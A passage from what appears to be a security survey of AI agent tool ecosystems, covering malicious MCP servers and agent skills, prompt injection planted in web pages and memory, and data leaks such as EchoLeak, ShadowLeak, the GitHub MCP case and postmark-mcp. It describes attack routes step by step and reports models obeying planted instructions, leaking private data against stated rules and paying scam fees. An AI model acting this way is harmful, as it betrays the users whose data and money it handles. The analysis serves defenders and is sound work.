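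Testing live servers avoids that last problem. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026, tested 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Most of its examples are again faults in the servers themselves. The paper also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later, so any count is soon out of date.

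The problem is worse for agent skills, which are folders of plain-language instructions for an agent, often with small programs that run on the user's computer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They used pattern matching, helped by a language model, to flag 4,287 for testing, then ran these in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and recorded the skills' behavior. Two reviewers examined the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of those collected.

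A single operator had published more than half of the 157. The true total is higher, because each run lasted at most a minute and some code waits longer than that. When the researchers rechecked a sample of the unconfirmed suspects, 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which would mean roughly 80 more among all the unconfirmed suspects.

Other counts come from different marketplaces and methods, so they can't be combined into a single figure. *Technical Report* (2026) combined an automated scan of the ClawHub marketplace with manual review and confirmed 76 malicious skills, counting copies separately. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes an automated detector that was right in 83% of the flagged cases that reviewers could decide. It found 82 skills that hid their purpose behind something useful. *MalSkillBench* (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills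 from public ClawHub repositories, most of them from a few large campaigns.

### Is this just a supply-chain problem?

One objection is that installing hostile software is dangerous with or without a language model. Criminals have long uploaded malicious packages to public software libraries, some under names that resemble popular ones, and taken over abandoned packages. Invariant itself compares rug pulls to packages on the Python Package Index that turn harmful after people trust them.

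Much of the evidence supports the objection. In *MalSkillBench*, 86.3% of the malicious skills told the user or the agent to install a fake dependency first, and the researchers conclude that most of the sample is supply-chain abuse in a new setting. Li and Gao found 516 server listings that a stranger could hijack by registering a GitHub account name that the owner had deleted or changed, which is also an old technique. If a local tool already runs with the user's full privileges, its provider can read the login keys directly and doesn't need to get the model to do it.

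The argument is weaker for remote tools. The flight-search firm runs its software on its own machines, so none of its code runs on the travel company's computers. In an ordinary program, a hostile flight service could return bad data, but it couldn't redirect an email sent through another company's mail service. Invariant's second demonstration showed that it can when a model has access to both services, even if the model never calls the flight tool. A developer who reviewed all the code would find nothing wrong, because the attack is a sentence in the tool's description.

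Attackers are using this method, though it isn't yet the main one. Of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, 24 (about 15%) tried to override the agent's instructions, and eight of those also relied on downloading and running outside code. Another 110 relied on outside code without trying to override the instructions. The malicious content was mostly prose, with 84.2% of the problems the researchers labelled appearing in the skills' instruction files, which a scanner that reads only program code would miss.

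### Pinning, signing and registry review

Pinning detects changes made to a tool after the user approves it. At approval, the application computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's description that changes if anyone edits the text. It recomputes the hash before later calls and stops if the two hashes differ. Invariant Labs recommended this in its first disclosure. Kraishan advises applications to also pin the server's host and the fingerprint of its software package, and to tell the user about any change.

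Pinning can't help if the description was hostile from the start. It doesn't cover responses, which are supposed to change, and a remote provider can alter its software without changing the description. It may also produce a lot of warnings, because half of the servers with several versions had changed something, nearly always for innocent reasons. People who see warnings every week will probably stop reading them.

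A signature ties a tool to a publisher's cryptographic key, so an application can detect an impostor. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes registries that accept a server without checking who is registering it, and recommends storing each server's key or certificate in the registry. This would help against lookalike names. On npm, a large library of JavaScript packages, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in an added word such as "server". In about 80% of the groups, the packages came from different developers. A signature would have made no difference in the Expedia case, because the publisher was who it claimed to be.

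Registries could also review tools before listing them. OpenAI did this for plugins and said it would remove any that changed, but Iqbal and colleagues called the review frail and found two pairs of duplicate plugins in the store. The two skill registries in Liu and colleagues' study had no central vetting. Kraishan wants the MCP registry to record every version of a tool's definition and to ask for new consent when a server moves to a new host. A server's popularity is a poor substitute for these safeguards. In Kraishan's census, the correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses found in it was 0.008, effectively zero.

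Registry maintainers removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues disclosed their findings. But the ClawHub scan found publishers uploading many malicious skills at a time and republishing the same one under new names, so removing a listing may not keep the skill out for long.

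## Instructions planted in web pages, search results and other public data

Even an honest search company returns text it didn't write, and any airline, blogger or reviewer whose page appears in the results could be an attacker.

### From a published page to the model's context

Planted text reaches a model in four steps.

1. Someone publishes the text on their own website, or in a comment or review on somebody else's.
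2. A crawler (a program that downloads web pages) copies the page, and a search engine adds it to its index.
3. The assistant sends a query, and the search engine ranks the page high enough to return it.
4. The application puts the page, or an extract from it, into the context, and the model reads it.

The attacker carries out only the first step and the traveller's assistant does the rest, so the attacker may never learn who she is. Unlike someone who sends an email, an attacker who publishes a page can't choose a specific victim and has to wait for readers, but can still aim at a group. Greshake and colleagues suggest that a government trying to identify journalists could plant text where people working on a sensitive subject are likely to look.

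An attacker's page reaches more people when it ranks higher in search results, and ranking largely determines how many. Suppose assistants run 20,000 searches for Lisbon–Oslo fares in a month, the page appears in 1% of them, and models follow the planted text in 5% of those cases. Ten sessions are then hijacked. If the page climbs until it appears in 20% of the searches, the number rises to 200, even though models follow the text at the same rate. A laboratory test that puts the page straight into the results measures only that 5% rate.

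Attackers can raise a page's search rank with the same search engine optimisation (SEO) methods that marketers use. They can also choose a query that few honest pages answer. The security firm Zscaler found a site that posed as the documentation for a fake Python library (*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, July 2026). Few other pages mention a library that doesn't exist, so the site had little competition in searches for the library's name. The attacker also had a project on the code-sharing site GitHub that linked to the fake documentation and probably supplied some of its visitors.

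### The first experiments

Greshake and colleagues began with a mock chat application, which they built before products such as Bing Chat came out. It gave GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model tools for searching the web, reading the page the user had open, fetching a web address, handling email, looking up contacts and storing notes. The researchers prepared everything the tools returned, so the attacks did not affect any real system.

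In one test, the application read an email containing planted instructions, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them. Another assistant that read the forwarded copy could do the same, so the text could spread like a computer worm. In a second test, the model fetched new instructions from a mock attacker's server before answering the user. These instructions only made it talk like a pirate, but the attacker could have replaced them at any time. In a third test, text in a mock Wikipedia article about Albert Einstein made the model run another search, which returned a longer set of instructions.

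The researchers then tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. They mainly used a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that let Bing Chat read whichever page the user had open. They put the planted text in files on their own computers and opened these in Edge. This kept the text off the public web, where it might have affected strangers, but it also bypassed the search engine, so the tests don't measure how often a search would have led Bing Chat to a hostile page.

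Bing Chat followed the page's text in a wide range of attacks:

- **Personal information.** The planted text gave Bing Chat the goal of learning the user's real name, but no method. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the weather. Bing Chat asked about his plans and his job, learned that he was a journalist, and later used his name in a message urging him to follow a link.
- **Fraud.** Bing Chat told the user that he had won a gift card and needed to verify his account to claim it. It added a warning that the offer would end soon, which the researchers hadn't asked for.
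- **False or missing information.** It denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. In another test it left *The New York Times* out of its answers, and in one session it defended this by citing an article that didn't support its claim about the paper's credibility.
- **Loss of service.** It spent so long on pointless background work that it often timed out without answering.

In the tests on false information, Bing Chat also ran further searches for evidence supporting the planted claim. A user who checks an answer by asking the same assistant for its sources may therefore get more support for the false claim.

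Greshake and colleagues give good evidence that these attacks were possible in 2023, but they report no success rates, so their experiments can't show how reliable any of the attacks were. They explain that the outcome of a conversation depends on what the user asks, how convincing the model is and whether it stays consistent over several replies, and they left measuring this to later work. They do say that their planted text often worked on the first attempt, and they left their spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attacks took.

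The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft, which has since renamed Bing Chat to Copilot, calls this kind of attack cross-prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) lists several protections for Copilot, including a filter for known injection patterns and a separation between the user's instructions and outside content.

### Manipulating search answers and recommendations

An attacker who wants to sell something only needs the assistant to recommend their product, not to send an email or run a program. The study of product listings described earlier measured this for a seller whose text the agent was certain to read. Tests of search agents also include competing pages.

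*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested whether manipulated web content would make 13 models endorse something. Each model faced 264 attacks, or 3,432 in total, and also did 44 runs with clean content. The researchers compared each model's answers under attack with its clean answers to the same tasks. Without this comparison, they might have blamed the attacker for a recommendation that the model would have made anyway.

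An agent often searches several times before it answers, and nobody can predict which search will return an unreliable page. *SafeSearch* (2025) tested whether the timing matters by forcing an agent to make tool calls and placing exactly one unreliable website in its results, in a different search round each time. The attacks didn't depend on a particular round. A page missing from the agent's first results can therefore still affect its answer if a later search finds it.

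Zscaler tested how much the other pages matter. It had found a site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency, that contained instructions for language models to treat it as the official site. Zscaler ran an agent on 26 different models, gave it the page's content, and asked which addresses it could trust for DeBank.

| What the agent received | Models that trusted the fake site |
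|---|---|
| The fake site and the official site | None |
| The fake site and other web pages, but not the official site | One (GPT-5.4) |
| The fake site alone | One (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

Zscaler concludes that a known genuine source protects the agent. This is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it, because the conditions differ by only one model in 26. It's more striking that nearly all the models recognised the fake even with nothing to compare it to. The question may have helped them, because Zscaler asked the agent to judge which sites were trustworthy, whereas a user who wants to check a balance would probably just ask for the login page.

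Search engines have dealt with much the same problem for decades. But a person reading search results can see when sites disagree, while an assistant typically merges them into one answer. Greshake and colleagues worried in particular about topics that users find hard to check, such as events reported only in a language they don't read.

### Browser agents

A browser agent reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms inside the user's web browser. The Bing Chat sidebar could only read pages and chat with the user, but newer agents also act on websites where the user has already logged in. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in a page to try to make the agent misuse those accounts. The attack depends less on search ranking, because the user may open the page herself, perhaps from a link in a message. The attacker doesn't have to own the page either, since the agent also reads instructions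 posted in a comment under a legitimate article.

*AI Security Report 2026*, published in July 2026 by the security company Check Point, describes two controlled tests of AI browsers, neither involving a real victim. In one, a single malicious calendar invitation led the browser to give up the user's saved passwords. In the other, the browser went through an entire phishing scam in less than four minutes without human involvement. It typed a password into a fake site, a step that normally depends on fooling a person.

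Developers can't simply reuse the filters they built for chat. When Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, it ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak but accepted the same kind of text from a web page. The filter checked what the user wrote but didn't check the page for commands.

Attackers can also take over a browser agent through another browser extension. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports research from July in which an extension the user had installed could trigger one assistant's built-in tasks and make it read the user's email. The flaw was in the software around the model, so it would remain even if the model ignored every instruction in web pages.

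### Planted text that stays in memory

Many assistants save notes, such as a user's job or preferred writing style, and add them to the context of later conversations. If planted text gets into these notes, the attacker needs the assistant to read the hostile page only once. The page may no longer exist when the effect appears, and the user has no obvious reason to connect the two.

Greshake and colleagues showed that planted instructions can persist between sessions, using a mock application that could store and read short notes. In the first session, the model read planted text and saved part of it as a note. The researchers then reset the application, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation. The model then read the note and began following the planted instructions again. The application treated the note as a record of what the user wanted, although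 the text came from a stranger.

Check Point Research describes a slower attack on an agent that took part in a Discord chat. A user with no special privileges sent ordinary messages over time, and the agent saved notes from them. Eventually the agent ranked this user's requests above its own rules and ran a harmful command it had previously refused. Check Point Research attributes this to the gradual rewriting of memory, not to prompt injection. The distinction seems small, since an outsider's text still overrode the developer's rules, but it matters in practice because a filter that checks each message separately could pass all of them.

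Companies are already trying to influence what AI assistants remember. Microsoft's security researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts designed to leave a lasting promotional note in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, not criminal groups, in fields including finance, health and law. One of them sold security products.

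The prompts came from buttons that companies put on their sites, offering to summarise an article with AI. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in, and that request also tells the assistant to remember the company as a good source. The text arrives in the user's input field, not from a page the assistant has read, so the model processes it as the user's own message and marking web content as untrusted doesn't help.

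Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many memories changed. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time. It has added protections to Copilot, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Copilot users can also view their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, though a note praising a plausible software company is easy to overlook.

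### What researchers have found on the public web

Several groups have looked for planted instructions outside the laboratory. They used different methods, but most counted pages that contain such instructions, whether or not any model obeyed them.

In the largest search, the academic study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) scanned about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. According to Check Point Research's summary, the study found roughly 15,300 planted instructions, or about one for every 78,000 addresses. About 70% of them were in parts of a page that visitors don't see. The motives ranged from sabotage to getting assistants to describe a company more favourably, and many of the people who planted them were ordinary marketers, publishers and site owners.

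In April 2026, Google reported on its own search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. Its researchers first searched for common injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified each passage by its purpose and whether it was out of place on the page, and people checked the results. The last two stages were necessary because most initial matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Such articles can easily match. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article from Palo Alto Networks' research team, begins with a note telling AI agents not to follow the examples it discusses.

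Most of the genuine cases Google found were pranks, promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, or requests to add helpful context to a summary. Some sites contained commands to delete a user's files, which Google's researchers thought were unlikely to work. A small number tried to steal data, but the example the researchers describe was a site owner's experiment. Google found few signs of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

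Google saw a 32% increase in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen extra pages or several thousand. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases misses instructions that are worded unusually.

Unit 42 is more alarmed and writes that attackers are "actively" using the method. It describes 12 cases from its monitoring data. Some were harmless, such as a blogger's attempt to make models repeat one word millions of times. Others were attempts to send $5,000 to an attacker's account or to get a phishing site recommended as the official site of a betting company. The most elaborate was a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to make an automated ad checker approve it.

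The most common aims in Unit 42's data were producing irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 doesn't publish the number of cases behind these percentages. It ranks cases by how much harm the instructions would do if a model carried them out, so a crude command to delete a database counts as "critical" even if no current model would follow it. Google and Unit 42 may well have seen a similar mix of cases and described it differently.

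Check Point Research measured traffic instead of web pages, using products that scan prompts on their way to AI systems. Between March and May 2026, the share of long prompts flagged as malicious rose about fivefold, to nearly 1%, while the share for short prompts hardly changed. Planted instructions usually arrive inside a long document or web page, so the company reads the rise as a sign that indirect injection is increasing. However, someone attacking a model directly can also type or paste a long prompt. The report gives no sample size for the increase, which covers only three months.

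These counts overlap, so adding them together would count the same attacker more than once. A site that tried to make agents buy running shoes appears in both Unit 42's March list and Zscaler's July list, where it is one of ten sites linked to the same GitHub account.

| Source | Where it looked | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 1.2 billion web addresses | About 15,300 planted instructions |
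| Google | Monthly archives of 2–3 billion pages | A 32% rise in malicious cases, with no totals |
| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring data | 12 described cases, and shares by aim |
| Microsoft | Links in email traffic over 60 days | 50 prompts from 31 companies |
| Check Point Research | Prompts scanned by its products | A fivefold rise in flagged long prompts |
| Zscaler | Malicious websites | Two campaigns, one with ten linked sites |

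### Evidence of victims

None of these counts identifies a person who lost money or data because an assistant followed instructions on a web page. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which text like the scam advertisement's fooled an ad checker in actual use. Google's report describes attempts that would manipulate AI systems "if successful".

Zscaler came closest to finding a victim. The site with the fake Python library told AI agents that they needed a $3 developer licence to fix an error, payable by card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler checked the public payment records of the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet and found that it had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for. Zscaler suspects that these payments came from earlier scams. Card payments wouldn't appear in the wallet. The site also showed the same demand to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size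 wouldn't prove that an agent had made it.

Zscaler then tested the page on an agent with browsing and payment tools. The agent had no spending limit and ran in a sandbox with no real money. It made the payment when it ran on four of the 26 models: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler calls its results evidence of "measurable real-world impact". They show that a real criminal's page can get some models to pay under permissive conditions, but all the impact was inside the sandbox. All four models are from older generations than the leading models at the end of 2026.

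Small payments would be hard to detect. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*). He recommends that a person approve every payment an agent makes. That would stop an agent from paying by itself, but a busy developer might still approve the licence fee, which was designed to look like a routine cost of finishing the job.

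The lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a traveller who gets a biased recommendation, or whose assistant spends $3 on a worthless licence, may never notice. Companies that run assistants, including Google and Microsoft, could in principle look for successful attacks by comparing what their models read with what the models did next. But the figures Google and Microsoft published come from archived web pages and links in email, not from such comparisons.

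## How sensitive data reaches tool providers and outside attackers

The flight assistant sends data to another company every time it looks up a fare, because the search firm can't find flights from Lisbon to Oslo without knowing the cities. Private data can leak in three ways: the assistant sends a provider more than the task requires, a provider misuses what it receives, or planted text makes the application send data to an outsider. The first two can happen without prompt injection.

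### What a flight search needs to know

When the assistant calls the search tool, its context may contain much more than the question about Oslo. The traveller may have mentioned that she is flying to see a heart specialist, and the assistant may have saved notes about her earlier trips.

| Information in the context | Does the fare search need it? |
|---|---|
| Lisbon, Oslo, return trip, dates in May | Yes |
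| One adult passenger | Yes |
| One checked bag | Yes, if the search includes bag fees |
| Her full name, date of birth and passport number | No, an airline needs these only when she books |
| Her sister's email address | No, only the email tool needs it |
| The most she is willing to pay | No, the assistant can filter the results itself |
| Her appointment with the specialist | No |
| Her earlier trips | No |

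A careful call contains only the first three rows, but the tool's design may lead the model to send more. If the schema has an optional field for "notes" or "customer context", the model may fill it with a summary of all the trip details it has, including the appointment and the budget. The search firm then learns about the traveller's health and how much it could charge her. The call may return the same fares as a careful one, so she sees no sign that anything went wrong.

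### Tools that ask for more than they need

*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff et al., 2024) measured how much data tools asked for in an early marketplace. In May 2024, the researchers collected 119,274 GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) and their 4,592 Actions, which are tools that connect a GPT to an outside web API. Each Action's specification describes its inputs in ordinary language, so the researchers could study them without running the tool. They used GPT-4o to sort the descriptions into 145 types of data, and reviewers who checked a sample found about 92% of the labels correct.

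About half of the Actions collected five or more items of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. Among the GPTs that used Actions, 46.5% had one that collected search queries and 6.5% had one that collected email addresses. OpenAI's rules prohibited collecting passwords, API keys and other credentials, but 9.1% of these GPTs had an Action that did so.

These counts don't prove that the tools asked for too much, because a calendar service may well need an email address. A recipe assistant called Healthy Chef is better evidence. Its recipe-finding Action received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while a second Action, from an advertising service called Adzedek, received the user's entire request, including health details that it didn't need.

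Most Actions (82.9%) came from someone other than the GPT's developer. One advertising tool, AdIntelli, appeared in 3.5% of the GPTs with Actions, so it could track the same person across GPTs. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) examined the outside services used by 5,498 LLM apps and judged that 29.27% of them collected too much sensitive data. Both studies describe the marketplaces of 2024, and Wu and colleagues' figures show what user data the tools could receive, not how often they received it.

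### Models that send more than they should

In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what private data a model puts into a tool call when the tool has room for it. The model received an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and had to prepare a neutral product offer. The benchmark's rules prohibited using any of these details, but the tool had fields that could hold all four. The researchers varied how strictly the instructions protected the data and how much other text in the context pressured the model to include it. Each of five models completed all 24 combinations once, for a total of 120 sessions.

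| Instruction about the four details | Sessions that leaked at least one |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these details unless authorised | 14 of 30 |
| Do not send them for this purpose, whatever a memo claims | 8 of 30 |

The models broke a stated rule in 40 of 90 sessions. When they leaked anything, they leaked an average of 3.25 of the profile's four details. Under the strictest instruction, the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing, but the three Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions.

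Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall leak rate (75.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest (20.8%). Haiku's rate is misleadingly low because the researchers could extract a usable call from only 14 of its 24 responses and counted the other ten as sessions without a leak. Five of the 14 usable calls (36%) leaked data.

The study leaves it unclear how often these models would overshare without any encouragement. At five of the six levels of pressure, the context included a request or memo that made the details look necessary, for instance for compliance, and the researchers treat this text as an attacker's. The sixth level had only empty fields, but the researchers don't report its results separately. The study also used a single task, and no data left the researchers' computer.

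Still, 40 violations in 90 sessions are good evidence that a privacy rule in the prompt won't reliably stop a leak. A monitor would have to inspect the inputs to the tool call, because the model's replies wouldn't be enough to catch leaks. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and the researchers' keyword search found no acknowledgment of an exception in any of them.

### A provider that copied every email

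An email service has to receive a whole message to deliver it, so limiting the tool call to the data the tool needs doesn't protect the message from a dishonest provider.

In September 2025, someone published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. According to Koi, the security firm that discovered the theft, the publisher had copied the code of Postmark's own MCP server and released 15 versions that worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled.

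The attack used no prompt injection. The model wrote a correct call with the right recipient, and the provider's program then added another recipient. Nothing in the model's context would have revealed the addition, and a model immune to injection would have leaked just as much. Users mistakenly trusted the package because of its name. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm.

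Koi estimated that the publisher was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but admits this is a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in use at separate organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reported only 1,643 downloads in total, so the package can't have kept up Koi's weekly rate for long. It also reported that the publisher first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. That leaves two days for building trust, although Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily routine. Neither source gives a count of the emails actually stolen.

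The publisher deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but this didn't remove copies already installed. Postmark told users to uninstall it, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords they had sent by email. A public database of software flaws lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 (OSV's *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). Pinning the package to an earlier version would have prevented the leak, but checking the tool's description for changes might not have, since the malicious change was in the code.

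### A provider that collects data from other tools

The publisher of postmark-mcp stole only emails that people sent through its own tool. A provider can also target data that the agent gets from other companies' tools. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with poisoned tool descriptions designed to make an agent finish the user's task and then make one extra call to the attacker's server. That call would report the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, that server's response and the agent's answer.

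The researchers tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B) with 555 requests and five MCP servers, including GitHub's and PayPal's. GPT-5 never produced a valid tool call on two of the servers, which left 18 combinations of model and server. Across these, the attack success rate ranged from 62.64% to 100%. When the extra call succeeded, 76.55% to 95.64% of the reported fields were accurate.

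In 16 of the 18 combinations, the agent's task completion rate changed by less than seven percentage points, so most users would have received a normal answer and had no reason to check for an extra call. Both exceptions involved GPT-5, which completed 21.5 percentage points fewer tasks on GitHub's server and 18.4 points fewer on the server of Mapbox, a mapping service.

Hu and colleagues also reproduced the leak in two real applications, Cursor and Claude Desktop, using their own test data. The attack works only if the user has enabled the attacker's server and the application allows the extra call without a separate check. All four models in the main test date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may resist the attack better.

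Filtering the descriptions worked badly. One detector flagged 91 of 100 poisoned descriptions, but also 136 of 159 genuine ones, because those also contain instructions. Another detector labeled all 100 poisoned descriptions safe.

### The lethal trifecta

An outside attacker who doesn't run any of the tools can get the data only if the application sends it out. Willison (2025) calls the combination that makes this possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out.

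The flight assistant has all three. It can access the traveller's bookings and contacts, it reads listings that strangers wrote, and it can send email. A stranger could therefore plant an instruction in a listing that gets the assistant to email them the traveller's bookings. The stranger would have nothing private to steal if the assistant couldn't access the bookings, and no way to instruct the model if it didn't read the listings.

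It is hard to block every channel through which an assistant can leak data. Removing its email tool would help, but it could still send data to the search company in a query. If it can open web pages, the URL it requests can carry data to whoever runs the site. Two flaws from 2025 show how easily a developer can overlook such a channel.

### EchoLeak: data in an image request

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using emails and files they can access. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of this data by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched.

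*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how Copilot leaked private data because it wrongly trusted an outsider's email. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. Its answer included an image whose web address contained private data. The program displaying the answer loaded the image automatically, and the request for it carried the data out. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

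To prevent this kind of leak, Microsoft filtered for planted instructions, removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and allowed images to load only from approved addresses. The attack got past all three defenses. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch outside content, so the request reached the attacker through Microsoft's own system.

Copilot couldn't send an email by itself, so a developer looking through its list of tools for ways data could leak could easily have missed this channel, which was in the program that displayed the answer. A check for the trifecta therefore has to cover the whole application, including features that look harmless, such as image loading.

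Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in production. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which data leaked when someone clicked a link. Aim Labs also reports that, according to Microsoft, the flaw affected no customers. The public catalogue entry lists no known exploitation, though that assessment dates from three days after the flaw became public (GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025).

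Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming content, and that Microsoft added options to keep it from using outside messages in some situations. An assistant that ignores outside email avoids that untrusted content but can't summarise a message from a client. Microsoft (2025) also describes using fixed rules, which don't depend on the model's judgement, to block known methods of sending data out. These rules can only block a method after somebody has discovered it.

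A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a planted email could make the agent search the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. Because the agent ran on the provider's servers, the request might never appear in the user's browser or their employer's security logs. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There was no evidence of a public campaign against real victims.

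### The GitHub MCP case: data published in plain sight

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can usually report a problem with a public project by posting an issue. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that an issue could make a user's agent leak data from private repositories.

In the demonstration, the user had a public repository and a private one, and had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The agent read an attacker's issue in the public repository and treated it as instructions. It then read the private repository and put information from it into a public pull request (a proposed change to a project), where the attacker could read it.

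One server supplied all three parts of the trifecta. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack exploited no bug in that server, and that the agent had access to private data because it worked through the user's account. Because the data never had to go to a suspicious address, a company monitoring its network would have seen ordinary traffic to GitHub. Data can therefore leak through any place where the agent can write and an outsider can read.

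The researchers said that the problem was in the architecture, not in the server's code (DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*). This makes it difficult to patch. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a scan for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories. The scan makes it harder to steal credentials through planted text, but it would probably miss a salary or the name of an unannounced product, because these look like ordinary text. Giving the agent access only to the public repository would have protected both kinds of data, but the agent could not then have worked on the private project.

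The trifecta explains both leaks well, but it isn't a complete test of whether private data is safe. Emails were stolen through postmark-mcp without any malicious instruction reaching the model. A provider can also profit from private data it never receives, as the seller did in Wang and colleagues' study of product listings. Other designs, called information-flow controls, track private data inside the application and restrict where it can go.

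### What consent screens cover

On a consent screen, the user typically approves or refuses the assistant's use of a tool. If the traveller agrees to a flight search, she probably expects the assistant to use her dates and not her medical appointment, but the screen doesn't distinguish between the two. Dong and colleagues similarly argue that tool permissions in general control whether an agent can call a tool, but not what information it can put in each field.

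Asking for approval before every call gives more protection if the screen shows the complete input. The traveller could notice her appointment in the notes field, and the GitHub user could stop the pull request. But Invariant's researchers suspected that many users would choose "always allow". This would be understandable, since an agent may make dozens of calls an hour and nearly all of them will be harmless.

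Microsoft (2025) warns that approval can also become outdated if the provider later changes the tool. With postmark-mcp, carefully checking each email before approving it wouldn't have helped, because the screen would have shown the correct recipient and the provider's program added the other one later. EchoLeak's final step needed no tool call, so the user had nothing to approve.

Microsoft's guidance for developers describes checking risky actions with the user as the last line of defence. That role is reasonable because people can probably carefully consider an occasional request to publish something or send money, but not every fare search.

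### What privacy policies cover

In a privacy policy, a provider says what data it will collect and what it will do with it. If the search firm is honest, its policy may tell the traveller how long it keeps her queries or whether it shares them with advertisers. A policy can't prevent the model from including too much in a call, it doesn't bind an outside attacker, and a dishonest provider can ignore it.

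Wu and colleagues checked how well the privacy policies of GPT Actions matched the data they collected. OpenAI required each Action to have a policy, and the researchers could download one for about 94% of them. Among Actions whose policy text appeared at least four times in the collection, 27.0% had an empty policy, 33.5% had the policy of another service, such as Google or GitHub, and 3.8% had a tracking pixel (a tiny image used to monitor visitors) in place of a policy.

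The study reports that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed their data collection, but its detailed results show that some of these Actions' policies mention the data only in vague terms. On the other hand, about 13% of the mismatches that the automated checker reported in a test sample were mistakes. One mistake was enough to exclude an Action from the 5.8%, so the true share may be higher.

Better policies alone would not have solved the problem, because OpenAI didn't require a policy for the GPT as a whole and the interface didn't show which Actions a GPT contained. A person asking Healthy Chef for a recipe would have had to find out that Adzedek was involved before she could look for its policy.

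## CVE-2023-29374: code execution through LangChain's maths tool

CVE-2023-29374 affected LLMMathChain, an early LangChain maths tool that ran model-written Python programs without checking them. In early 2023, an attacker who controlled such a program could take or change anything the application's server could reach.

In LangChain, a chain is a ready-made series of steps that puts a user's text into a prompt, sends the prompt to a model, and processes the reply. A developer could add one such chain, LLMMathChain, to an application in a few lines of code.

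### From a question to a running program

Suppose the travel company used LLMMathChain as its calculator. A harmless sum would work like this:

1. The traveller asks what a €189 return fare comes to with a €35 bag fee in each direction.
2. The chain inserts her question into a prompt template, a fixed text asking the model to write Python code that solves a maths problem.
3. The model replies with a one-line program that prints 189 + 2 × 35.
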